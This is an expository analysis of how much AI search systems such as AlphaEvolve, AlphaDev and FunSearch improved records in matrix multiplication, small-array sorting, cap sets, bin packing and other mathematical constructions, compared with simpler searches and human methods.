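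The savings in the June paper ranged from 0.1% to 3.7%, with a median of about 0.9%. The largest was for 9×15×15 matrices, where the number of multiplications fell from 1,284 to 1,236. AlphaEvolve's average saving was higher, at 2.5%, but its formats were much smaller, so removing a single multiplication could save 2% or 3%. The June paper also added 23 schemes with an implied exponent below Strassen's, bringing the total to 52. One of them multiplies 5×5×12 matrices with 204 multiplications, using only the coefficients −1, 0 and 1, and has an implied exponent of 2.797.

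Only about a tenth of the 207 improvements came directly from flip graph search. Most came from the serendipitous product, a construction that Warren Smith introduced in 2002 and Sedoglavic later generalized. The ordinary way to combine two schemes is to apply one to blocks of the matrices and use the other to multiply those blocks. The number of multiplications in the combined scheme is then the product of the numbers in the original two. For example, a 2×3×4 scheme with 20 multiplications and a 2×4×2 scheme with 14 give a 4×12×8 scheme with 280.

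The serendipitous product saves more when multiplications in the first scheme share a factor. In Perminov's example, eight of the 20 multiplications form four pairs, and the two multiplications in each pair use the same sum of A entries. Each pair therefore multiplies one A block by two B blocks, which is the same as multiplying it by one B block twice as wide. That takes 26 multiplications instead of 2 × 14 = 28, so the four pairs reduce the count by eight, from 280 to 272.

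Random search supplied about 25 million distinct schemes for this construction. The most useful ones often didn't have the fewest multiplications. For 3×4×13 matrix multiplication, Perminov chose a scheme with 123 multiplications over one with 117 because more of the multiplications in the larger scheme shared factors.

The June collection also includes schemes with 73 multiplications for 3×4×8 and 79 for 3×5×7, in each case one fewer than AlphaEvolve's. Most flip graph searches cannot find AlphaEvolve's best-known result, a 48-multiplication scheme for 4×4 matrices, because they work modulo 2 or allow only −1, 0 and 1 as coefficients, and the scheme needs halves. Kaporin's numerical search, which also had no learned model, did reach 48.

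### Fifty years at 23 multiplications

For 3×3 matrices, no search of any kind has beaten the 23 multiplications of Laderman's 1976 scheme, though matching it is easy. More than 95% of Kauers and Moosbauer's random walks reached 23 multiplications within 10 million steps, but none reached 22.

*So Many Ways to Multiply 3 × 3 Matrices* (Perminov, 2026), published in November, gives 62,029 schemes that use 23 multiplications, no two of which are related by a symmetry. Together with an earlier collection, this makes at least 78,634 known distinct schemes. More than half of the new ones came from numerical optimization and the rest from flip graphs.

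An earlier neural network pipeline produced 15,316 schemes of 568 types, where a type records the ranks of the coefficient matrices in each multiplication. Without using those schemes, Perminov's searches found all 568 types and tens of thousands more.

The random walks modulo 2 could not have reached 22 multiplications, because Tejasvi Singh Tomar proved in October 2026 that 23 is the minimum modulo 2. The minimum is therefore also 23 for schemes with whole-number coefficients. In ordinary arithmetic, 21 or 22 multiplications might still suffice, but a scheme with rational coefficients would need fractions with even denominators, such as halves. Searches restricted to −1, 0 and 1 therefore cannot find such a scheme.

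The number of multiplications stayed at 23, but the number of additions fell. Laderman's scheme used 98 additions. Reusing intermediate sums cut this to 62, and other schemes with 23 multiplications lowered it in steps to 55 by 2026, or to 51 if the matrices are first converted to different coordinates. At least one of these steps, a scheme with 60 additions, came from a method that trains a neural network.

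These savings matter more than one would expect from the multiplication count. When a program applies a 3×3 scheme with s additions recursively, the total number of operations approaches 1 + s/14 times the number of multiplications. Going from 98 additions to 55 lowers that factor from 8 to about 4.9, which saves 38% of the operations on large matrices. Strassen's method still needs fewer operations once the matrices are large enough, because its implied exponent is lower.

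### Language models with and without evolution

Flip graphs depend on the algebra of matrix products, so they cannot replace AlphaEvolve on other problems. A simpler alternative for those problems is to keep the language model and remove most of the search system around it. Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026) tested this in *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, using nine mathematical problems from the AlphaEvolve white paper. They compared it with ShinkaEvolve, a similar open-source system, because AlphaEvolve wasn't available.

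They compared it with two simple methods. Random sampling asks the model for many programs independently and keeps the best one. Sequential sampling asks for a batch of programs, shows the model a random selection of those that ran without errors, regardless of score, and asks for another batch. It repeats this a few times. Each method had a budget of $20 per problem for Gemini 2.5 models and used the same short prompt, with few hints.

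Random sampling matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on four of the nine problems, and sequential sampling did so on six. The simple methods finished in one to three hours, while ShinkaEvolve took about ten. In a separate test on ten hard optimization tasks, with 50 programs per method, both simple methods beat ShinkaEvolve on eight.

Sequential sampling matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on four of the nine problems, probably with a much smaller budget. It fell far short on some of the others. For the problem of how many equal spheres can touch a central sphere in 11 dimensions, AlphaEvolve found an arrangement of 593, while both simple methods stopped at 438 and ShinkaEvolve at 402. Runs with a $20 budget therefore cannot show whether simple sampling would reproduce AlphaEvolve's harder results.

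The study has other limits. Gideoni and colleagues ran ShinkaEvolve only once per problem because of the expense, so a score of six out of nine could easily change on a second run. The simple methods used only Gemini 2.5 Pro, whereas ShinkaEvolve also used cheaper models. Most importantly, all three methods relied on a language model, so the results cast doubt on the value of elaborate selection but not of the learned model.

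This is compatible with AlphaEvolve doing worse on matrix products when it did not reuse earlier programs, since sequential sampling also reuses programs and did better than independent sampling. Building on earlier attempts may help even if choosing carefully among them adds little.

The choice of language model may not matter much on easier problems. *CodeEvolve* (2025) presents another open-source system and tests it with several models on a circle-packing problem. GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and o4-mini all beat AlphaEvolve's published score of 2.93794. The smaller gpt-oss-20B also beat it, by 0.06% with a score of 2.93957, but needed 50 extra rounds.

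### Learned model, human set-up or computing power?

How people pose a problem can matter more than the search. Gideoni and colleagues showed this with an uncertainty inequality, where the aim is to minimize a constant. With the original formulation, AlphaEvolve, ShinkaEvolve and both simple methods all lowered the best value from 0.3523 to 0.3521, about 0.06%. The researchers then rewrote the problem to make it easier to optimize and to cover a larger class of functions. For the same $20, ShinkaEvolve and both simple methods reached 0.3482, a further 1.1% reduction.

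Expert advice in the prompt can also affect results. On a circle-packing problem, ShinkaEvolve found the best known bound in all three runs with a prompt full of expert advice, but in only one of three with a minimal prompt. Six runs are too few to measure the effect, but they show how one system could look better than another because its prompt contained more advice.

Gains in matrix multiplication depend to different degrees on learned models, human ideas and computing. AlphaTensor's learned model was the first to find a way to multiply 4×4 matrices using 47 multiplications, but later searches showed that the model was not necessary. Mathematicians replaced it with a well-chosen set of moves, which also reduced the computing needed. Most of Perminov's 207 improvements rest on a human construction and a modest amount of computing.

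Faster hardware and programming contributed more to the 7×7 record. In five-minute tests starting from the textbook method, two earlier flip graph programs never saved more than three of the 343 multiplications, while Medley and colleagues' program saved eight on average. It took about 385 times as many steps per second as the earlier program for graphics chips. The advantage is smaller at equal cost. Medley and colleagues estimate that about 88 ordinary processor cores, which rent for the same price as one H200 graphics chip, would reach 341 multiplications in five minutes with the original flip graph program, compared with 335 for their program on the H200.

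The learned model's share of the gains is hardest to estimate for AlphaEvolve, because the researchers shaped the search themselves and did not publish how much human time or computing it took. Davis adds that AlphaEvolve has many optional settings, and that finding good ones for a new problem may take an unknown amount of experience and experimentation.

AlphaEvolve's clearest advantage over flip graphs is that it can work on more kinds of problems. A flip graph needs moves that turn one correct solution into another, and someone has to invent them for each kind of problem. AlphaTensor was also narrow. According to Davis, DeepMind has conceded that it could not extend the system beyond its original matrix problems. AlphaEvolve can take on a new problem once someone has written an evaluator and a starting program. This may save researchers the work of designing a specialized search, even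 where such a search would find gains just as large.

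## How much did AlphaDev speed up sorting?

In 2023, Google DeepMind reported that its AlphaDev system had found new routines for sorting three to five numbers. These routines take 49% to 79% less time than the code they replaced in a widely used C++ library, but they speed up sorting of large arrays by only about 1% on average. Most of the gain on short inputs came from avoiding branches, a technique programmers already knew, rather than from AlphaDev's new instruction sequences.

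### Why a library needs a routine for three numbers

Libraries usually sort a large array by splitting it. Quicksort picks one element, the pivot, moves smaller elements to one side of it and larger ones to the other, then does the same to each side. This produces many tiny pieces, which a short specialized routine can sort faster than further splitting would.

The compiler project LLVM adopted AlphaDev's routines in libc++, its C++ standard library. The library has separate routines for sorting three, four and five elements. For 6 to 23 elements it uses insertion sort, which slides each element into place among those already sorted. It also uses the three-element routine to choose pivots. *Faster sorting algorithms discovered using deep reinforcement learning* (Mankowitz, Michi and colleagues, 2023), the paper that introduced AlphaDev, estimates that programs call these routines trillions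 of times a day.

The best human-written routines were sorting networks, which are fixed lists of comparators. Each comparator compares the values in two positions and swaps them if they are in the wrong order. A network can sort three values by comparing positions 2 and 3, then 1 and 3, then 1 and 2. For example, 3 2 1 becomes 3 1 2, then 2 1 3, then 1 2 3.

The order of comparisons never depends on the data, so the program needs no branches, which are jumps to different code depending on the result of a comparison. A processor predicts which way each branch will go and starts work on that path early. On random data it often predicts wrong and has to discard that work, which slows the program down. A branch-free routine instead uses conditional moves, which copy a value only if the last comparison came out a certain way.

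On x86 processors, such as those made by Intel and AMD, a comparator takes four instructions. The first copies one value to a spare register (a storage slot inside the processor), because a later instruction may overwrite the original. The second compares the two values, and two conditional moves then put them in order. Reading n values from memory and writing them back takes another 2n instructions. The standard networks for three, four and five values have 3, 5 and 9 comparators, so the human benchmarks that AlphaDev had to beat were 18, 28 and 46 instructions.

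### Writing a program one instruction at a time

AlphaDev plays a single-player game much like AlphaTensor's, with the same kind of tree search and neural network. Each move adds one x86 instruction to the end of a program. The unfinished program then runs on a set of test inputs, and the network receives the instructions so far and the resulting contents of the registers and memory. The reward depends on how correct the outputs are and how fast the program is. Training took at most two days.

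Mankowitz and colleagues measured speed in two ways. For branch-free programs, they penalized each extra instruction, because length and running time had a correlation of 0.98 or more. For programs with branches, the correlation fell to 0.65 when sorting up to three elements and to −0.68 when sorting up to five, where shorter programs tended to be slower, so they rewarded shorter measured running times instead. Timing every candidate would have taken too long, so they trained the network to predict running times and measured fewer than 0.002% of the programs.

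To check correctness, the game ran each program on every possible ordering of the inputs, including ties. There are 13 orderings for three elements, 541 for five and 47,293 for seven. Sorting networks need fewer tests because of a classic theorem that a network that sorts every sequence of 0s and 1s sorts every sequence. The theorem doesn't hold for assembly programs in general. The researchers give a 26-instruction program that sorts every sequence of four 0s and 1s but fails on 4, 3, 2, 1. They proved a version of the theorem for a restricted class of programs and kept the search within that class. A variant of AlphaDev then saved three instructions on six elements, two on seven and one on eight.

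### Instruction counts and running times

The table gives the lengths of the shortest programs AlphaDev found. The times in the last column are for different programs, which it found in separate runs optimized for speed.

| Routine | Human benchmark | AlphaDev | Instructions saved | Time saved when aiming for speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly 3 elements | 18 | 17 | 5.6% | – |
| Exactly 4 elements | 28 | 28 | 0% | – |
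| Exactly 5 elements | 46 | 42 | 8.7% | – |
| Up to 3 elements | 33 | 21 | 36.4% | 3.9% |
| Up to 4 elements | 66 | 37 | 43.9% | 5.3% |
| Up to 5 elements | 115 | 63 | 45.2% | 5.8% |
| VarInt decoding | 31 | 27 | 12.9% | 67.1% |

The variable-length routines show that the number of instructions saved can be a poor guide to the gain in speed. The human benchmark for up to four elements contains a full sorting network for each length, and it checks the length to choose which one to run. AlphaDev's version sorts the first three elements and, if there is a fourth, runs a simplified routine to put it in its place. Removing the duplicate code saves far more space than time, because a program runs only part of its code on any one input. On a problem from a programming contest, AlphaDev's program had 29 instructions to the human program's 13 but took 11.7% less time, because it replaced slow multiplications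 with additions and subtractions.

AlphaDev's largest gain was in decoding VarInt, a format that Google's Protocol Buffers use to store whole numbers in as few bytes as possible. Its decoder was about three times as fast as the human benchmark on single values. Each VarInt byte holds seven bits of the number and one continuation bit, which is 1 if another byte follows. A decoder normally uses one instruction to test the continuation bit and another to clear it. AlphaDev's decoder does both with one addition of a negative number, which clears the bit and sets a processor flag that later instructions can check. This probably accounts for only part of the gain, because the benchmark also has branches and AlphaDev's decoder has none.

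### How the swap move saves an instruction

AlphaDev shortened the three-element routine with what Mankowitz and colleagues call the swap move. Let A be the first value, and let B and C be the other two after the first comparator has put them in order, so that B ≤ C. The remaining two comparators have to produce these outputs:

- first position: min(A, B, C)
- second position: max(min(A, C), B)
- third position: max(A, C)

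Because B ≤ C, the first output is min(A, B), so one copy is unnecessary. The second comparator leaves min(A, C) and max(A, C) in two registers, while a third still holds A. The standard code copies min(A, C) into that third register, then replaces it with B if B is no larger than min(A, C). AlphaDev's code omits the copy, so the register still holds A when the comparison happens.

If B is no larger than min(A, C), B overwrites the register, so the register's earlier contents don't matter. If B is larger, then min(A, C) < B ≤ C, so the smaller of A and C is A, which the register already holds. The result is correct in both cases. In *Understanding DeepMind's Sorting Algorithm*, Justine Tunney (2023) marks the redundant line in the assembly code and notes that the program works without it.

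The swap move applies three times in libc++'s five-element routine, cutting it from 46 instructions to 43. AlphaDev's shortest program had 42, but the researchers used a 43-instruction one because it gave more efficient C++ code. For eight elements, AlphaDev found a similar "copy move", which replaces max(B, min(A, C, D)) with max(B, min(A, C)). This works because earlier comparators guarantee that D is at least min(A, C).

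### From 70% on five elements to 1% on large arrays

Mankowitz and colleagues report speed gains of up to 70% for sorting five elements and about 1.7% for sorting more than 250,000. Both figures compare the new routines with libc++'s old ones, which used branches. The table shows how the gain shrinks as the input grows, using times in nanoseconds per element for 32-bit integers on an Intel Skylake processor.

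| Elements | Old routines | AlphaDev's routines | Difference | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6.79 | 1.98 | 4.81 | 70.9% |
| 16 | 10.5 | 9.5 | 1.0 | 9.1% |
| 256 | 25.8 | 24.7 | 1.1 | 4.1% |
| 1,024 | 32.8 | 31.9 | 0.9 | 2.8% |
| 16,384 | 47.2 | 46.3 | 0.9 | 1.9% |
| 262,144 | 61.4 | 60.8 | 0.6 | 1.0% |

The new routine can sort a five-element array by itself. With 16 elements, the library uses other code for much of the sorting, and the saving falls to about 1 nanosecond per element. The saving stays near that level for longer arrays because the library splits them into smaller pieces, and each element reaches a routine for tiny arrays at most once, at the end of the splitting. Longer arrays take more rounds of splitting, so the same nanosecond is a smaller share of the total time per element.

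The 1.7% figure is for 32-bit integers on an ARM processor. Mankowitz and colleagues tested three types of number on three processors, and at 262,144 elements the results ranged from 2.8% faster to 1.2% slower. The nine results averaged about 1% faster. The only clear slowdown was for floating-point numbers on Skylake.

### Branch-free code or new instructions?

Mankowitz and colleagues credit the gains in libc++ to both branch-free code and the swap move, but their own measurements suggest that the swap move contributed very little. The new four-element routine is a standard sorting network with five comparators and doesn't use the swap move, yet it takes 57% to 75% less time than the old routine. The reductions for three and five elements are similar.

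The ARM results support the same conclusion. On ARM, a conditional instruction can write its result to a new register, so a comparator doesn't need the extra copy that the swap move removes. The new routines still took 49% to 61% less time there.

*Synthesis of Sorting Kernels* (Ullrich and Hack, 2024) compared the effects of removing branches and removing one instruction from routines that sort three elements. A routine with branches took 27.7 milliseconds to sort a set of random inputs, a branch-free version with 18 instructions took 6.6, and AlphaDev's version with 17 took 6.7. Removing the branches therefore cut the time by 76%, while removing the extra instruction saved no measurable time. In a quicksort, the 18-instruction version was again slightly faster than AlphaDev's (778 milliseconds against 787), but in a merge sort AlphaDev's was 1.6% faster.

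Branch-free sorting networks predate AlphaDev. *Applying Sorting Networks to Synthesize Optimized Sorting Libraries* (2015) showed that carefully written network code beats insertion sort on small inputs and is useful as the last step of quicksort. *Engineering Faster Sorters for Small Sets of Items* (2020) tested many versions on 2 to 16 elements. These routines in the C++ library did not use the technique and, according to Mankowitz and colleagues, had not changed in over a decade. Rewriting them with known methods would therefore have achieved much of the 70% speedup.

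### Is 17 the minimum?

Mankowitz and colleagues also ran a brute-force search to prove that no program shorter than 17 instructions sorts three elements. It covered about 10³² programs and took more than three days, even with rules for skipping hopeless candidates. A month after the paper came out, Neri published two shorter programs in *Shorter and faster than Sort3AlphaDev* (2023). One has 14 instructions and uses a loop. The other has 15 and no branches, but it looks up the final positions in a small table and uses types of instruction that AlphaDev's programs do not.

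Ullrich and Hack presume that the proof covers only programs made of moves, comparisons and conditional moves, which would make it compatible with the counterexamples. They confirmed the result for that set of instructions. Their count leaves out the six instructions that read and write memory, so the 17-instruction program for three elements counts as 11. They found 5,602 correct programs of that length and none shorter. They also proved that four elements need 20 instructions, or 28 with reading and writing. The human benchmark for four elements was already at that minimum, so AlphaDev could not have improved on it. Nobody has proved a minimum for five elements.

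Allowing different instructions saves more time than shortening programs that use only the original ones. Processors also have instructions that return the smaller or larger of two values, and a comparator built from these takes three instructions instead of four. Ullrich and Hack's best routines using these instructions took 21% less time than their best routines using conditional moves for three elements, 26% less for four and 28% less for five. Even plain sorting networks using these instructions were faster than any routine they found with conditional moves.

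Much larger sorting networks may have more room for improvement. For 31 inputs, the smallest known network has 180 comparators and the best lower bound is 141, according to *Infinity Machine* (2026), which describes an AI research agent that tried to find a smaller network.

### Random search and a search on a notebook

To test whether AlphaDev needed its neural network, Mankowitz and colleagues replaced it with a random search that edits programs and usually keeps the changes that help. They gave the random search at least as much computing time as AlphaDev. It never found the shortest program for three, four or five elements when it started from nothing, but it matched AlphaDev on all three, with less computing, when it started from a near-optimal program such as a sorting network. For three elements, the whole improvement is one deleted line, so the match there is unsurprising.

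The random search did worse on the variable-length routines. It found no correct program when it started from nothing, and even from a near-optimal start its programs were slower than AlphaDev's. In the worst case it went through 31 trillion programs, compared with 12 million for AlphaDev. But random search looked for short programs, because timing every candidate was impractical, and it timed them only at the end. Short programs for sorting up to five elements tend to be slow. AlphaDev could aim for speed because its network predicted running times. The experiment is good evidence that this prediction helps, but it doesn't show how well random search would do with the same predictor.

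Ullrich and Hack later showed that a search can find the fixed-length routines from scratch without a neural network. Their search runs each unfinished candidate on every ordering of the input and counts how many different arrangements remain. A finished routine leaves only one. The search extends the most promising candidates first, merges those that behave identically, and drops any that leaves more arrangements than the best candidate one instruction shorter. The table compares search times, using Ullrich and Hack's figures for the two DeepMind methods.

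| Search | 3 elements | 4 elements | 5 elements |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaDev | 6 minutes | 30 minutes | about 1,050 minutes |
| Random search from a near-optimal program | 0.4 seconds | 0.6 seconds | about 345 minutes |
| Ullrich and Hack, on a notebook | 0.1 seconds | 2.4 seconds | 11 minutes |

The notebook's search was about 95 times as fast as AlphaDev's for five elements and thousands of times as fast for three, on far less hardware. But its program for five elements appears to be one instruction longer than AlphaDev's shortest, and its rule for dropping candidates can discard the best solutions. The search also depends on knowledge specific to sorting. Ullrich and Hack tried a range of general-purpose tools, including constraint solvers and planning programs, and none could handle four elements.

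### Faster routines and disputed benchmarks

Ullrich and Hack listed every 17-instruction program for sorting three elements and timed them all. The fastest took 5.8 milliseconds, 13% less than AlphaDev's, and the slowest took 10.9. Programs of the same length can thus differ in speed by a factor of almost two, so instruction count predicts speed less well than the correlations in the AlphaDev paper suggest. For five elements, Ullrich and Hack's best routine took 8% less time than AlphaDev's.

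Neri wrote a straightforward C++ routine for sorting three elements that compiles to 18 instructions and ran 1.06 to 1.29 times as fast as AlphaDev's, depending on the compiler and processor. In Ullrich and Hack's tests, AlphaDev's routine was slightly faster than Neri's on its own but slower inside a quicksort or merge sort. The differences are small enough that the surrounding code can change which routine is faster.

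The measured speed-up depends on the baseline. *Improving Merge Sort and Quick Sort Performance by Utilizing Alphadev's Sorting Networks* (Aly, Jensen and ElAarag, 2025) reports a speed-up of 1.5 times over classical quicksort, but on arrays of 10,000 elements that were already sorted. Justine Tunney found that a simple quicksort that uses insertion sort for small pieces ran faster without the special routines for two to five elements, at 275 megabytes per second instead of 255. That test used a single computer and a different program from libc++, but it shows that a faster small routine doesn't always make the whole sort faster.

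AlphaDev's routines have nevertheless stayed in use. *Introduce branchless sorting functions for sort3, sort4 and sort5* (Gelmi, 2022), which was submitted in January 2022 and accepted that April, added them to libc++ more than a year before the AlphaDev paper appeared. In the May 2026 source code, the routines for three and five elements still use the swap move, and the one for four is still the standard network. libc++ uses these routines only for numbers stored side by side in memory and sorted in the usual ascending or descending order, and uses routines with branches for everything else.

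Developers have since had to weigh speed on small inputs against speed on large ones. They withdrew a 2024 rewrite of this code because it seemed to slow sorting of small inputs. Klauser (2024), in *Reapply "[libc++] Simplify the implementation of std::sort a bit"*, restored it that October because it had fixed an earlier slowdown on larger ones.

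## How large are the gains in cap sets, bin packing and other constructions?

AI search has improved the best known constructions by from less than 0.001% to about 8%, with most gains below 2%. Later results have beaten many of these records, some by more than the original gain. In online bin packing, which calls for a procedure rather than an object, an evolved rule uses up to 3.6% fewer bins on the kind of data it was evolved on.

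### Sets with no three points on a line

A cap set is a collection of points in n dimensions, no three of which lie on a line. Each point is a list of n digits, each 0, 1 or 2. Three different points lie on a line if, at every position, their digits are either all the same or all different.

In two dimensions there are nine points, and four of them, 00, 01, 10 and 11, form a cap set. Adding any of the other five would complete a line: 02 with 00 and 01, 12 with 10 and 11, 20 with 00 and 10, 21 with 01 and 11, and 22 with 00 and 11. No cap set in two dimensions has more than four points. Mathematicians know the maximum only up to six dimensions, where it is 112.

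*Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues, 2023) introduced FunSearch, a Google DeepMind system, and applied it to the search for larger cap sets. FunSearch evolves only a short function that assigns each point a priority. A fixed program uses these priorities to build the set, repeatedly adding the highest-priority point that doesn't complete a line.

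The priority function makes a large difference. If every point has the same priority and the program considers the points in numerical order, it selects exactly the points with no coordinate equal to 2. In eight dimensions that is 2⁸ = 256 points, half as many as FunSearch's best function gives.

FunSearch improves the function with a loop like AlphaEvolve's. Each prompt contains two earlier versions of the function, with the better one last. A version's score is the number of points in the resulting set. FunSearch keeps several separate populations of programs. Every four hours it deletes the weaker half of the populations and restarts each deleted one from a good program in a surviving population. The published results used about a million samples from Codey, a Google model for writing code.

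AlphaEvolve is FunSearch's successor. According to Novikov and colleagues, FunSearch evolves a single function of up to 10 to 20 lines, while AlphaEvolve can evolve hundreds of lines. They also report that FunSearch uses millions of samples from small models, while AlphaEvolve needs only thousands from stronger ones. FunSearch's evaluator must finish within 20 minutes on one processor, but AlphaEvolve's can take hours. Davis considers the drop in samples the most surprising of these differences.

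### 512 points instead of 496

FunSearch found a cap set of 512 points in eight dimensions. *Artificial intelligence and inherent mathematical difficulty* (2024) gives the previous record as 496, so the gain is 3.2%. Only four of 140 runs reached 512.

That record still stands, but the set has a short derivation. Holden (2026), in *Large caps in F₃⁹ and F₃¹¹*, starts from Hill's cap, the classical set of 112 points in six dimensions, and replaces two of its coordinates with four new ones by a fixed rule. The rule turns each of 16 points into eight and each of the other 96 into four, which gives 8 × 16 + 4 × 96 = 512 points. The result is FunSearch's set in different coordinates. Romera-Paredes and colleagues had already noticed a resemblance to Hill's cap. A mathematician could have found the set by hand, though this is easier to see with the answer known.

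Holden used the same rule to build a set of 1,104 points in nine dimensions, 2.0% more than the previous record of 1,082. In 11 dimensions, Holden raised the record from 5,504 to 5,744, or 4.4%, with a different construction that also starts from Hill's cap. It cuts the cap into three slices, then makes 80 copies of each point in one slice and 32 of each point in the other two. The slice copied 80 times had 40 points in the older construction. Holden chose one with 45, which adds 5 × (80 − 32) = 240 points. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra helped with the exploration and the code.

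### The growth rate of cap sets

The growth rate of a cap set of c points in n dimensions is the n-th root of c. Joining every point of one cap set to every point of another gives a larger cap set whose dimension is the sum of the two, so any rate reached once can also be reached in higher dimensions. Mathematicians are more interested in how high the rate can go as n grows, and the 512-point set doesn't help with that because its rate is 2.181, lower than the 2.196 of Hill's cap.

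The best rates in 2023 came from a method that Yves Edel published in 2004. It divides a long list of digits into blocks and fills each block from a stock of small cap sets. An admissible set is a collection of patterns that specify which small set goes into which block. The patterns must differ so that points built from different patterns never form a line. More patterns of a given kind give a higher rate.

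FunSearch first found a complete admissible set with 12 blocks, which raised the rate from 2.2180 to 2.2184. When the researchers read the program, they noticed that it treated the 12 positions as four groups of three, and that rotating the positions within a group left the set unchanged. They then had FunSearch search only for sets with this kind of symmetry, which shrank the search space enough for it to handle 24 blocks. It found 237,984 patterns, which give a rate of 2.2202. Most of the total gain of 0.0022 came after the researchers noticed the symmetry.

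A gain of 0.0022 is only 0.1% of the rate, but it compounds with each dimension and doubles the size of the cap set in about 700 dimensions. Romera-Paredes and colleagues call this gain the largest improvement in 20 years. The table shows the records before and after.

| Record | Method | Rate | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edel, 2004 | Product construction | 2.2174 | – |
| Tyrrell, 2023 | Admissible set found with a logic solver | 2.2180 | 0.0006 |
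| FunSearch, 2023 | Larger admissible set | 2.2202 | 0.0022 |
| Naslund, by 2024 | Mathematical construction | 2.2208 | 0.0006 |
| Naslund, by 2026 | Mathematical construction | 2.2218 | 0.0010 |
| Lu, 2026 | New kind of recursive construction | 2.2292 | 0.0075 |

FunSearch's rate was the record for less than a year. The survey *Past and future of the cap set problem* (August 2024) already lists Eric Naslund's higher rate of 2.2208. A year later, *X-evolve* (2025) used another language-model system to find an admissible set with 1,270,863 patterns. It presents the resulting rate of 2.2203 as a new bound, but Naslund's was higher.

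The largest step came in November 2026, when Lu (2026) proved in *A Constructive Lower Bound for the Growth Constant of Ternary Cap Sets* that the rate exceeds 2.2292, an increase more than three times as large as FunSearch's. In earlier constructions, the small building blocks could not contain lines. Lu allows lines in the blocks, which makes room for more points, and adds a layer of coding that keeps lines out of the finished set. The proof ends in a finite integer calculation that a computer can check. The new rate is still far below the proven upper limit of about 2.755.

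### A bin packing rule that leaves fewer awkward gaps

In online bin packing, items of various sizes arrive one at a time, and a program has to put each into a bin before the next arrives. The aim is to use as few bins as possible. Two standard rules are first fit, which chooses the first bin with enough space, and best fit, which chooses the fullest bin that still has room. FunSearch started from best fit and evolved a function that scores the bins.

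The table shows the percentage by which each rule's bin count exceeded a lower bound on the number of bins needed if all the items were known in advance. The OR sets are public benchmarks. The item sizes in the other three sets follow a Weibull distribution, which resembles the sizes of many real computing jobs. The last column shows how many fewer bins FunSearch's rule used than best fit, as a share of best fit's total.

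| Test set | Items | First fit | Best fit | FunSearch | Bins saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OR1 | 120 | 6.42% | 5.81% | 5.30% | 0.5% |
| OR2 | 250 | 6.45% | 6.06% | 4.19% | 1.8% |
| OR3 | 500 | 5.74% | 5.37% | 3.11% | 2.1% |
| OR4 | 1,000 | 5.23% | 4.94% | 2.47% | 2.4% |
| Weibull | 5,000 | 4.23% | 3.98% | 0.68% | 3.2% |
| Weibull | 10,000 | 4.20% | 3.90% | 0.32% | 3.4% |
| Weibull | 100,000 | 4.00% | 3.79% | 0.03% | 3.6% |

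With 100,000 items, FunSearch's rule used 3.6% fewer bins than best fit, removing 99% of best fit's excess over the lower bound. No rule could save more than another 0.03% in that test, so the gain was nearly the largest possible.

Best fit often leaves a small gap that no later item will fill. FunSearch's evolved rules all put an item into a nearly full bin only if the fit is very tight, and otherwise choose a bin that will have more space left over.

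Whether a gap in a bin is too small to use depends on the sizes of the items still to come. FunSearch evolved separate rules for the OR and Weibull sets, training each on the same kind of data it was tested on. Best fit makes no assumptions about the items, so part of FunSearch's gain comes from fitting the rule to the data.

Later tests confirm the gain on the original benchmarks but not far beyond them. *Data-Driven Discovery of Interpretable Kalman Filter Variants through Large Language Models* (2025) reran FunSearch's rule on the four OR sets, and it beat best fit on all of them. *Beyond the Hype* (2025) tested five rules evolved with language models on larger and more varied datasets. *An In-depth Study of LLM Contributions to the Bin Packing Problem* (2025) reviews this kind of benchmarking and reports that many such rules overfit, doing poorly outside narrow groups of similar cases.

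The best rule also depends on bin capacity. *HiFo-Prompt* (2025) compared rules on Weibull data with several bin capacities and numbers of items. Its own evolved rule beat FunSearch's in every combination except 10,000 items with a capacity of 100. However, the paper was evaluating its own method and used only five test cases per combination.

### AlphaEvolve on more than 50 problems

Novikov and colleagues applied AlphaEvolve to more than 50 mathematical problems. It matched the best known construction on about 75% of them, beat it on about 20% and did worse on about 5%. Many of the matched constructions are probably already optimal, so AlphaEvolve's success rate was higher than 20% on the problems where improvement was possible. Davis counts 13 improved problems: seven in elementary geometry, five in analysis and one in combinatorics. Novikov and colleagues did not publish a list of the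 others.

The gains in this first set were all about 1.5% or less. One of the largest was in packing 12 hexagons of side 1 into a larger hexagon, whose side fell from 4.0 to 3.942. Another was in placing 11 points in a triangle so that no three of them form a very small triangle. The area of the smallest such triangle grew from about 3.6% to 3.65% of the whole triangle's area.

The smallest gain was on a problem that Paul Erdős posed in 1955. The goal is to split the numbers from 1 to 2n into two groups of equal size, A and B, so that when every member of B is subtracted from every member of A, the most common difference occurs as few times as possible. For the numbers 1 to 4, the groups {1, 2} and {3, 4} give the difference −2 twice, whereas {1, 4} and {2, 3} give four distinct differences.

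For large n, the smallest possible count of the most common difference is a fixed multiple of n. Mathematicians had proved that this multiple lies between 0.379005 and 0.380927. AlphaEvolve lowered the upper bound to 0.380924, a reduction of 0.0008%. The lower bound limits any possible reduction to about 0.5%.

### What the study of 67 problems found

Bogdan Georgiev, Javier Gómez-Serrano, Terence Tao and Adam Zsolt Wagner ran a larger test in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, trying AlphaEvolve on 67 problems from the mathematical literature, some of them already solved. They mostly chose problems they could restate as a search for an object with a high or low score, and they reported every problem they tried, even those they attempted only briefly. AlphaEvolve matched the best known result on most of the 67 and improved several. Preparing a problem usually took a few hours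 at most.

The largest gain was on what Novikov and colleagues call the second autocorrelation inequality. The problem is to find how close to flat the distribution of the sum of two random numbers can be when both are drawn independently from the same distribution. A perfectly flat distribution of the sum scores 1, and numbers spread evenly over an interval give a score of 2/3. In a quick experiment, AlphaEvolve raised the best known score from 0.8892 to 0.8962, using a distribution made of 50 steps.

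Boyer and Li then reached 0.9016 with gradient-based methods. Georgiev and colleagues responded by running AlphaEvolve for longer. It also arrived at gradient-based methods, and reached 0.961 with a distribution of 50,000 steps. The total gain was 8.1%, ten times the gain from the quick experiment.

On other problems, AlphaEvolve improved only the lower-order terms. A Kakeya set in a finite grid contains a line in every direction, and the aim is to make it small. In three dimensions, with p points along each side, the best known sets had about p³/4 + 7p²/8 points. AlphaEvolve's construction has the same two leading terms and improves only the later ones, so the gain as a fraction of the set shrinks toward zero as p grows.

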